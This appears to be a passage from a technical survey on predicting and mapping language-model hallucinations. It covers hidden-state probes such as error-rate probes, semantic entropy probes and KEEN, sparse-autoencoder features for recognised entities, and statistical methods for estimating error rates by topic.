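The probe did not transfer well between tasks. Ji and colleagues found that a probe trained on translation was correct on only 37.50% of question-answering prompts, worse than random guessing at 50%. A probe trained on question answering was correct on 73.32% of prompts from question-answering datasets it had not seen. Researchers who want to map factual recall should therefore train probes on factual questions, preferably in the same format as those they will score.

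### The expected error rate

A single greedy answer can give a misleading label. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over dozens of rare wrong answers. If its greedy answer is correct, the label is "right", even though most of its sampled answers are wrong.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained probes to predict the error rate instead. For a question x, this is the total probability of all the incorrect answers:

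p\*(x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · 1[a is incorrect]

Here p(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Nobody can list every possible answer, so they sample N answers and use the share that are wrong:

ŷ = number of incorrect answers / N

They draw ten samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The resulting estimate of the error rate is unbiased, and they prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same samples has a lower variance. It is still noisy for any one question. If the true error rate is 70%, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.14.

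The probe's prediction p̂ is trained to minimise

L = −[ŷ log p̂ + (1 − ŷ) log(1 − p̂)]

Ordinary logistic regression uses the same loss with ŷ equal to 0 or 1. If ŷ is 0.7, the loss is lowest at p̂ = 0.7, so training pushes the prediction towards the error rate. Researchers who have already run SliCK can compute ŷ from its counts, without sorting facts into categories. A fact with 3 correct answers among 160 samples would get a target of 0.98, though this error rate is measured at SliCK's temperature of 0.5.

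Miftakhova and Zaytsev also changed what the probe reads. Their attention probe combines the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer:

ĥ = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

The vector q is learned along with the rest of the probe. A token whose hidden state has a large product with q gets a large weight αⱼ, so the probe can focus on, say, an unfamiliar name in the question. Logistic regression then predicts the error rate from ĥ.

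They tested five models of up to nine billion parameters on Natural Questions, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). These are the AUROCs averaged over the five models:

| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model if it can answer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe, single label | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
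| Attention probe, single label | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Attention probe, error rate | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Attention probe on the finished answer, error rate | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Switching from a linear probe to an attention probe helped more than switching to error rates as training targets. But the linear probe took as input the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the prompt, which may work less well than the last token's hidden state at a well-chosen layer. The benefit of error rates is modest and somewhat uncertain. On HotpotQA, two of the five models score the same with either target, to two decimal places of a percentage point, which would be a strange coincidence if the probes were trained separately. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, training on error rates lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.74 to 0.57.

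A bigger problem for mapping is that every prompt in the main experiments told the model to answer from an included paragraph. The scores therefore mostly reflect how well the probes predict reading errors, and could be higher or lower for facts the model has to recall. The argument for training probes to predict error rates still applies to stored knowledge, because it does not depend on where the answer comes from.

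Error-rate targets require more answers during training, but the probe needs none to score a new question. Raising the number of samples from three to ten improved AUROC on HotpotQA by 1.6 points for Llama-2-7B and 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B (a point is 0.01 of AUROC). If the total number of answers is fixed, it may be better to spread them over more questions. Miftakhova and Zaytsev derive a bound on the probe's error with a sampling-noise term that depends on the total number of answers and another term that depends on the number of questions. Using more questions for the same number of answers should reduce the second term without changing the first, but they did not test this trade-off.

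### Disagreement in meaning

Measuring error rates requires reference answers, which can be scarce for obscure topics. Semantic entropy can be computed without them. It measures how much a model's sampled answers to a question differ in meaning, on the theory that a model that has learned the answer will give it consistently.

To calculate it, researchers sample several answers and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question asks for a capital. A second language model usually makes this judgement. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

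H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

If seven of ten answers are Paris, two are Lyon and one is Rome, H is about 0.80. It is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.30 if all ten differ.

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also has a semantic entropy of 0. A map based on semantic entropy would therefore miss consistent errors, such as a popular misconception that the model learned from its training text.

Measuring semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, because it requires sampling several answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict it from one hidden state. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, calculated the semantic entropy and divided the questions into high and low groups, using the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then trained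 each probe, a logistic regression, to predict a question's group. For short answers, about 2,000 training examples were enough.

Across four question-answering datasets and several models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 when given hidden states from the end of a short answer. They performed only slightly worse with hidden states from the end of the question.

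Predicting actual errors is harder. Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with similar probes trained on right-or-wrong labels, this time reading hidden states at the end of the answer. On the datasets used in training, the two kinds performed about equally well, differing on average by less than three AUROC points either way. On other datasets, the semantic entropy probes were better by 2 to 10 points, depending on the model and answer length. They were still less accurate than semantic entropy calculated from ten new samples, which required much more computation.

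Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on right-or-wrong labels may learn to recognise the subjects a model does well on in one dataset, which helps little on another. Semantic entropy probes can learn shortcuts too. For Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions, even probes on early layers had very high AUROCs. They probably just recognised the yes-or-no questions, whose answers can differ in only a few ways.

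In another test, Kossen and colleagues got more reassuring results by adding a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The passages raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and reduced its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages. At least some of what the probe detects therefore changes with the information the model has, even when the question stays the same.

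### Learned prompt embeddings

A linear probe has to work with whatever hidden states the model produces when it reads the question. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found that changing the input could make errors easier to detect. They insert a few extra vectors among the embeddings, which are the vectors the model assigns to the input tokens before the first layer. They train these extra vectors, which don't correspond to any words, together with the probe's weights and keep the language model fixed.

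The inserted vectors affect the hidden states of the tokens after them, much as an instruction at the start of a prompt would. The probe then applies the usual logistic regression to one of these altered hidden states. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, five inserted vectors and the probe together have 24,577 trainable parameters, about six times as many as a linear probe alone.

Of the three datasets in the study, TriviaQA is the most relevant to mapping because its questions ask for stored facts. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on 10,000 of them and tested on 17,944, with these AUROCs at the end of the answer:

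| Model | Linear probe | With prompt embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 | 0.868 |

The other datasets were GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). Prompt embeddings gave a reliable improvement in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the smallest model on MedQA, where neither method did much better than guessing.

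The best result for mapping came from moving the new probe to the end of the question. In eight of the nine combinations, it still beat a linear probe that could read the finished answer. Some of this advantage may come from the new probe having more parameters, and Mrykhin and Malykh did not compare it with an attention probe or other larger probes.

The method takes more compute to train than a linear probe. A linear probe can reuse stored hidden states, but each change to the inserted vectors requires another pass through the model. Training took about 85 minutes on one H200 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. Scoring a new question takes one pass and no sampled answers. The inserted vectors would probably affect the model's answers, so a chatbot would need a separate pass without them, but mapping needs only the scores.

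Probes that used prompt embeddings still transferred poorly to new datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.63 with prompt embeddings and 0.55 without. On MedQA and GSM8K, both methods scored below 0.57, which is too close to chance to be useful for mapping the areas where a model tends to hallucinate.

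### Which layer to read

The best layer to probe varies across models and studies. Ji and colleagues got their best results from the deepest layers of Llama-2-7B, while Miftakhova and Zaytsev, who tried five depths in each model, usually found that intermediate layers were among the most informative. Mrykhin and Malykh searched the layers of three Qwen3 models and found that, for probes at the end of the question, the median best layer was 19 of 28, 25 of 36 and 53 of 64, which is 9 to 11 layers before the last.

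The best layer to probe also depends on what the probe is trained to predict. For short answers from Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, Kossen and colleagues got the best results from layers 18 to 22 with right-or-wrong labels and from layers 28 to 32 with semantic entropy. For longer answers, intermediate layers were more often the best at predicting semantic entropy. They suggest that the last layers mainly serve to choose the next word, which may have little to do with whether the answer as a whole is certain.

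One pass through the model computes the hidden states of every layer, so researchers can store the states from several layers and compare them on the second set of questions with little extra computation. A layer around two thirds of the way through the model is a reasonable place to start.

### Invented entities in long answers

A single score for a question doesn't show which facts in a long answer are wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. They looked for invented entities, such as people, dates and citations, because these occupy specific tokens, whereas a claim may be spread over a whole sentence.

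To get labels, they had models write long answers to prompts from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual detail, and from their own extension, about ten times as large. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two as hallucinated, so some true but poorly documented details are probably mislabeled.

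A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a separate test, the researchers inserted known errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling method found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probes' measured performance is also somewhat uncertain because their test labels come from the same method.

The probe applies logistic regression to each token's hidden state at a layer 95% of the way through the model, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. An error may be confined to part of a labelled phrase, such as the last two digits of "born in 2002", so during training the loss gradually shifts from treating every token in a hallucinated phrase as an error to requiring a high score on at least one of them. All tokens in a supported phrase should score low.

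Obeso and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. This changes the model, so the result isn't strictly a probe, and it can alter the answers unless training penalises such changes. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, where HealthBench is a set of medical prompts that the detectors had not trained on:

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
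|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy from repeated samples | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Detector with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On long answers, the linear probe was clearly better than repeated sampling and needed much less compute, since it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. Its advantage is smaller and less consistent on short answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, next-token uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection of hallucinated tokens.

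These scores are still too low for many uses. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe catches 65% of the hallucinated entities in the 70B model's LongFact answers. Obeso and colleagues used a LoRA detector to make the model stop and abstain when a token's score was too high. On SimpleQA, reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also lost about half the correct answers. The detectors can also miss false claims about real entities, such as crediting a book to the wrong author, because neither the book nor the author is invented.

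Searching the web to label answers is the expensive step, but other researchers may be able to reuse the labels. A detector for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own. Training only on short answers, which are much cheaper to label, gave AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC when tested on short ones.

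Token-level scores help to locate errors within a topic by showing, for example, that dates are less reliable than names. However, like *FActScore*'s verdicts, they cover only what the model mentions, and they require it to write an answer first. Scores at the end of the question are therefore a better basis for mapping error-prone topics, and researchers can use token-level scores to check the map's predictions against long answers on the same topics.

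## Estimating how much a model knows about an entity

The probes described so far score one question at a time, so a map built from them needs questions about every person, place and film it covers. Gottesman and Geva (2024) instead score the entity itself in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. Their probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), predicts the share of questions about an entity that the model will answer correctly, using only the hidden states the model computes for the entity's name.

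KEEN relies on earlier interpretability research, which found that a model gathers facts about an entity in the hidden state of the name's last token. For the Eiffel Tower, this is the token "Tower", the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. A linear function of that hidden state can often recover individual facts. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) supports this by showing that a linear transformation of an entity's hidden state also yields related entities. If the facts are in the hidden state, a simple probe might be able to estimate how many there are.

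### How KEEN computes a score

The model reads "This document describes [entity]". The opening words keep the name out of the first position in the input, where hidden states tend to be unusual. KEEN then works in four steps:

1. Take the hidden states of the name's last token at three consecutive layers, centred three quarters of the way through the model. In a model with 32 layers, these are layers 23, 24 and 25.
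2. Rescale every entry at every layer so that it runs from 0 to 1 across a set of entities. If an entry ranges from −3 to 5, a value of 1 becomes 0.5.
3. Average the three rescaled vectors into one vector, z.
4. Compute the score ŷ = sigmoid(θ·z), where θ holds one learned weight for each entry.

Training adjusts θ to minimise (y − ŷ)², where y is the share of questions about the entity that the model answered correctly. When Gottesman and Geva left out the sigmoid, the predictions bunched around 0.5. Early layers gave worse results than the chosen layers, the last three layers did about as well, and using five layers didn't help.

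KEEN's training targets come from questions about 3,472 entities sampled from PopQA, a question set based on Wikidata. The set was extended to 42 relations, which gave about 5.3 questions per entity. Pythia 12B, for example, answered two thirds of 12 questions about George Washington correctly. Of the entities, 2,223 were used for training, 555 for choosing settings and 694 for testing.

The model got credit for a fact if its answer to at least one wording of the question contained any accepted name for the right answer. This rule is far more lenient than SliCK's exact matching. It avoids marking paraphrases as errors, but also gives full credit when the model recalls a fact under only one wording.

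### How well the scores predict accuracy

Gottesman and Geva report Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A correlation of 1 is a perfect fit, and squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained. The table compares KEEN with the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page and with a similar probe trained on the output of the last attention layer, which moves information between tokens.

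| Model | Page views | Attention probe | KEEN | Variance KEEN explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 46% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 34% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 36% |

KEEN therefore leaves more than half the variance between entities unexplained. Its root mean squared error is between 0.20 and 0.25, so an entity with a score of 0.5 could easily have an accuracy of 0.3 or 0.7. Some of this error comes from noise in the targets. If a model can answer half of the possible questions about an entity, its accuracy on five of them has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Averaging over many entities removes much of this noise, so KEEN is probably more useful for comparing groups of entities than for judging a single entity.

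Averaging doesn't remove a second error, which is that KEEN's scores are too high for entities the model knows little about and too low for those it knows well. This is expected of a regression that explains less than half the variance. On a map, the weakest areas would look somewhat better than they are. The order of the areas may still be right, but a developer who wants to reinforce every entity below 30% accuracy would probably miss some by selecting only those with scores below 0.3.

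Gottesman and Geva also trained KEEN to predict the factual precision of biographies, measured by FActScore, the share of claims that a reference source supports. The correlation was 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B, the only two models they tested. These figures are less certain than those for questions. The p-values reported for Vicuna imply a test set of about 39 people. At that size, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

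A probe trained on the short questions also worked on biographies. For Vicuna, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with biography precision and 0.60 with question accuracy. This is useful because short answers take much less work to check than every claim in a biography.

All these models date from 2019 to 2023. KEEN works on several model families, so it could plausibly work on newer ones, but the correlations may not carry over. A current model probably answers nearly every common question about famous entities, so KEEN would mostly have to predict differences among obscure ones. Anyone using it on a new model should measure the correlation again. Training the probe took one to 30 minutes, so most of the work is collecting labelled answers.

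Once trained, KEEN needs one pass through the model per entity. Gottesman and Geva estimate that asking the questions takes 5.3 to 27 times as long, depending on how many tokens are in the answers. The answers then need checking against references.

### Popularity as a baseline

Models tend to know more about famous subjects, and page views are easy to look up, so a probe that only measured fame would not be worth building. In the table, KEEN predicts question accuracy much better than popularity does. Popularity explains only 6% to 10% of the variance.

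That comparison puts popularity at a disadvantage, though. Pearson correlation measures how closely data follow a straight line, and page views are extremely skewed. A model can't be a thousand times as accurate about an entity with ten million views as about one with ten thousand, so a few very famous entities distort the fit. Taking the logarithm of the views helps because each tenfold increase then counts as an equal step.

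In a footnote, Gottesman and Geva report trying a version of this. For Vicuna's biographies, the correlation with popularity rose from 0.37 to 0.65, close to KEEN's 0.66. They say KEEN remained better for every other model and task but don't give the numbers, so the size of its advantage over popularity on short questions is unclear. A researcher building a map should compare KEEN with log page views from the start.

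An entity's popularity, like a count of training documents, can't show whether one model has learned more about the entity than another, or whether further training has changed what a model knows.

### Tokens that mark clusters and holes

The weights of a KEEN probe are hard to interpret because each entry of a hidden state has no obvious meaning. Gottesman and Geva therefore trained a second version on vocabulary projections. At its last step, a language model multiplies a hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to the hidden states of a name shows roughly which tokens they are most associated with. The second version's correlations with question accuracy were within 0.01 of the original's.

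They then kept only the 50 tokens that most influenced the prediction. The correlation fell to between 0.48 and 0.64, but the list of tokens was now short enough for a person to read. Tokens that raised the score included "Senator", "Players" and "Quantum" for Pythia 12B, and "athlet", "GitHub" and "Movie" for Vicuna 13B. Tokens that lowered it were often numbers, abbreviations or fragments of words, such as "16", "imi" and "istol".

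The positive tokens point to clusters of knowledge. Pythia answered 35% of questions correctly for the average entity, but 75% for the football club AC Milan, whose hidden states gave "Players" a high score. Vicuna averaged 45% and correctly answered every question about the Charlotte Hornets, a basketball team with a high score for "athlet". The tokens reflect loose associations more than strict categories. For example, *Moneyball*, a film about baseball, had a high score for "Players", and Chelsea Clinton had one for "Senator". Gottesman and Geva chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how consistently such clusters appear.

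Holes are harder to describe this way. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the hidden states of little-known entities contain less information and so favour less meaningful tokens. Such tokens would help to detect a hole, but a fragment like "istol" doesn't show what the missing knowledge is about.

Tokens such as "Movie" also suggest that the probe partly detects the type of entity. Questions about a film cover its genre or director, while questions about a person may cover a sibling or a mother's name. If the model answers one set of questions more accurately, the probe can improve its prediction from the entity's type alone, without estimating how much the model knows about the particular film or person.

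### Reusing a probe after fine-tuning

To test whether KEEN follows changes in a model's knowledge, Gottesman and Geva used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities, then scored the results with the probe they had already trained. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. The score therefore depends on what the model has learned, although the paragraphs would also have made the entity's name more familiar to the model.

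In contrast, for 256 entities outside the training paragraphs, accuracy fell after fine-tuning but the KEEN scores stayed roughly the same. Either the probe failed to detect a loss of knowledge, or the facts were still in the hidden states but the model had stopped producing them.

Gottesman and Geva investigated whether answers that a model lost after fine-tuning on passages about a person named Adil Shamoo could be recovered. They selected 85 other entities for which the model's accuracy had dropped but the scores had not. Average accuracy for this group fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. The steady scores are not a finding, because they were a condition for selecting the entities.

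They used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one point in a model's computation to another and then lets the computation continue. In the first experiment, they gave the fine-tuned model a question, took the hidden states of the entity's name from an intermediate layer, and inserted them at the second-to-last layer of the same model. This bypassed most of the later layers for the name, and accuracy rose by 0.24. In the second experiment, they took the hidden states of all tokens and inserted them at the second-to-last layer of the original model before fine-tuning, and accuracy rose by 0.27. Both results are close to the original 0.50.

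The recovery in accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because Gottesman and Geva tried hidden states from four layers and counted a question as correct if any of them produced the right answer. For one entity, "Recovery", accuracy was 0.17 before fine-tuning, 0 afterwards and 0.67 after patching into the original model, so patching can evidently produce answers that the original model didn't give when asked normally. But lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because many of the questions ask for things that are hard to guess, like a film's composer or a person's father. At least some of the facts were probably still in the fine-tuned model's hidden states.

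A KEEN probe trained before fine-tuning can therefore overestimate how often the model will answer correctly afterwards. It should be tested again after any substantial training by asking the new model about a sample of entities and comparing its accuracy with the probe's old scores. If the two no longer match, the probe needs new labels. Retraining the probe will only help if the hidden states contain some sign of which entities the model has become less accurate about. If the later layers cause the losses, a probe that reads later hidden states may work better.

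The old probe is still useful for comparison. If it gives an entity a high score but the model has started answering questions about that entity poorly, the model may still store facts that it no longer produces. Gekhman and colleagues found similar hidden facts in models without this kind of training.

KEEN also can't identify which facts a model is missing. For example, a score of 0.55 for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended. And it can't score questions that aren't about a particular entity, such as how exercise affects mental health. KEEN is best suited to a first pass over many entities, followed by question-level probes for those with low scores.

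### Features for known and unknown names

A low KEEN score means the model will give few correct answers, but it may abstain instead of giving wrong ones. In Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B, KEEN scores fell as the share of questions answered with phrases like "I don't know" rose. To map hallucinations, researchers also need to know what makes a model abstain.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal of whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

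h ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a dictionary vector, usually called a feature, and aⱼ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. The vector b is the same for every hidden state. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing h and the number of active features. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so researchers train it first and then look for features that match a concept.

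Ferrando and colleagues collected over 34,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 models about their attributes. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then calculated, for every feature,

s = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

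and the reverse for features of unknown entities. To find general features, they picked those whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest.

The best features separated known from unknown names in all four types, and they appeared in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and another was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on invented titles such as *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often, as expected.

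These tests used only clear cases, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right. A model has heard of such entities but knows little about them, so they are especially important for mapping where it hallucinates. An entity can also be mislabeled as known because the model guessed a city's country, or as unknown because the model failed on the particular attributes asked about.

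To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B:

h_new = h + αd

Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Altering the weights so that no layer could write along this feature's direction made it decline far fewer than normal. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The features were found in the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, so the chat training probably made use of a signal that was already there.

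The interventions were very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state, and setting α too high damaged the answers. Without intervention, the model gave Berlin as the birthplace of a player called Leo Barnhorst. At α = 200 it declined to answer, but at 500 it began describing him as a footballer. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect recall. When a model answers a question about an entity, attention heads in later layers copy the relevant attribute from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads put more weight on the name when the entity was known. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this weight even for known entities. These features may therefore influence whether the model can retrieve a fact as well as whether it attempts an answer.

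Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature that helps predict errors on individual questions in Gemma 2B, an earlier Gemma chat model. It was active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a patient's condition that officials had not made public. Its activation just before the answer distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.73, excluding questions the model declined to answer. That's a respectable result for a single feature, but a trained probe can combine many features.

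### The default refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more interpretable copy of part of the model, containing 30 million features, and traced which features influenced one another on a given prompt. They then tested the most important links by changing features in the original model.

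When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drove this reply. Features active on almost any user's prompt activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly.

For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". To check this, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features on the question about Jordan sometimes led to evasive replies such as "Underspecified".

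This account of how Haiku decides to abstain is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have a clear effect. The tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. Still, two groups using different methods on different models found that recognition signals influence whether a model answers, which is reasonably good evidence that the general mechanism is real.

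### Familiar names with few stored facts

The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a co-author whose name it apparently didn't recognise.

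Entities like Karpathy can make a map of hallucinations look very different from a map of missing knowledge. Suppose a model can correctly answer 5% of questions about an obscure chemist and 40% of questions about a moderately famous one. It doesn't recognise the first name, so it answers only 10% of the questions, half of them wrongly. It recognises the second and answers 95%:

| | Obscure chemist | Moderately famous chemist |
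|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 40% |
| Wrong | 5% | 55% |
| No answer | 90% | 5% |

An accurate KEEN score would be much lower for the obscure chemist, but the model would hallucinate eleven times as often about the famous one. A map could avoid treating the obscure chemist as the greater risk by storing estimates of both how often the model answers correctly and how often it answers at all for each entity. To estimate the answer rate, researchers could train a second probe to predict the share of questions the model answers, or use the activation of a known-entity feature. Entities with a high answer rate and a low KEEN score would be the most likely to cause hallucinations.

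Asking a model whether it knows an entity is a poor way to estimate how much it knows. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (July 2026) uses a better behavioural test.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asks a model one open question about each person, giving their role, affiliation and field so that the model doesn't confuse people with the same name. A judge then gives credit only for specific facts that the question didn't contain, so a generic biography built from the hints scores nothing. An open question avoids penalising a model that recognises someone through one fact but can't recall another. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works where hidden states are unavailable.

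*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that whether a model answers depends on the type of question as well as on whether the model recognizes the entity. For some relations, a single linear function (plus a constant) maps a model's hidden state for almost any subject to the right object. The hypothesis is that such a function easily produces a plausible object even for a subject the model has never seen, whereas relations without one depend more on facts about the particular subject and so make abstention more likely. The study tests this with made-up subjects and 15 relations, and counts any definite answer as a hallucination. If the hypothesis is right, one answer rate per entity is too coarse, and a map of hallucinations should record a separate rate for each relation.

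## From scored facts to a map of topics

A knowledge map needs one estimate per topic, such as the share of facts about opera singers that a model doesn't know. A topic can be any group of facts, including a single relation such as the birthplaces of opera singers. Most topics are too large to label in full with SliCK, so researchers can label a sample, score every fact with a probe, or combine the two.

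### Estimating a rate from a sample

Suppose a researcher draws 200 facts from a topic at random and SliCK labels 60 of them Unknown. The estimate for the topic is 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.032

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 24% to 36%. Its width depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the topic's size, so a sample of 200 facts gives about as precise an estimate for a topic of a million facts as for one of ten thousand. Halving the width requires a sample of 800 facts.

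This formula fails for small samples. If none of 20 sampled facts is Unknown, it gives 0% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval, a better method for proportions, runs from 0% to 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the simple formula for intervals with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Facts about the same entity cause a different problem, because a model tends to know several of them or none. With m facts per entity and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 200 facts concern 40 singers, five facts each, and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 2.2 and the interval widens to 21–39%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard errors on popular benchmarks. It is better to sample many entities and ask one or two questions about each.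 *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that with only a handful of entities, the interval is too narrow even after the usual adjustments.

A topic table without sample sizes can therefore mislead. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) lists hallucination rates for 21 clusters of user questions, from 0% for three of them to 60% for two, but gives no counts. The rate for chatbots and online AI tools is 41.67%, which matches 5 errors in 12 cases. If those are the real counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 68%, so the cluster's rank is very uncertain.

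The estimate also depends on where the sample comes from. A random sample of Wikidata measures how much of Wikidata the model lacks, but the model probably knows a larger share of what users ask about. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes the opposite approach, an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that language models wrote from memory. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's claims, the checks supported 68.4%, refuted 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%. Because the model chose what to write about, it could have large gaps in its knowledge and still have few claims refuted.

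### Topics with few facts

Ten labelled facts say little about a topic, but results from other topics can help. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combine the two sources of information:

estimate = w·d + (1 − w)·r, where w = A / (A + σ²)

Here d is the rate in the topic's own sample, and r is the rate that a regression predicts from the other topics. σ² is the sampling variance of d, and A is the average squared distance between the true rates and the regression's predictions. A small sample has a large σ², so the estimate moves towards r.

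Suppose the regression predicts that 30% of a topic's facts are Unknown, A is 0.01, and 8 of the topic's 10 sampled facts are Unknown. Then σ² is 0.016, w is 0.38, and the combined estimate is 49%. If 160 of 200 sampled facts were Unknown, w would be 0.93 and the estimate would be 76%.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this by estimating the accuracy of four small open models on datasets with between 40 and more than 200 groups of questions. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimates had a mean squared error 30% lower on average than the topic's own rate and 20% lower than the regression alone. Their intervals were also about 20% narrower than those from the topic's own sample, and most still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. On TriviaQA, the dataset closest to plain recall, the error was 21% lower than for the topic's own rate.

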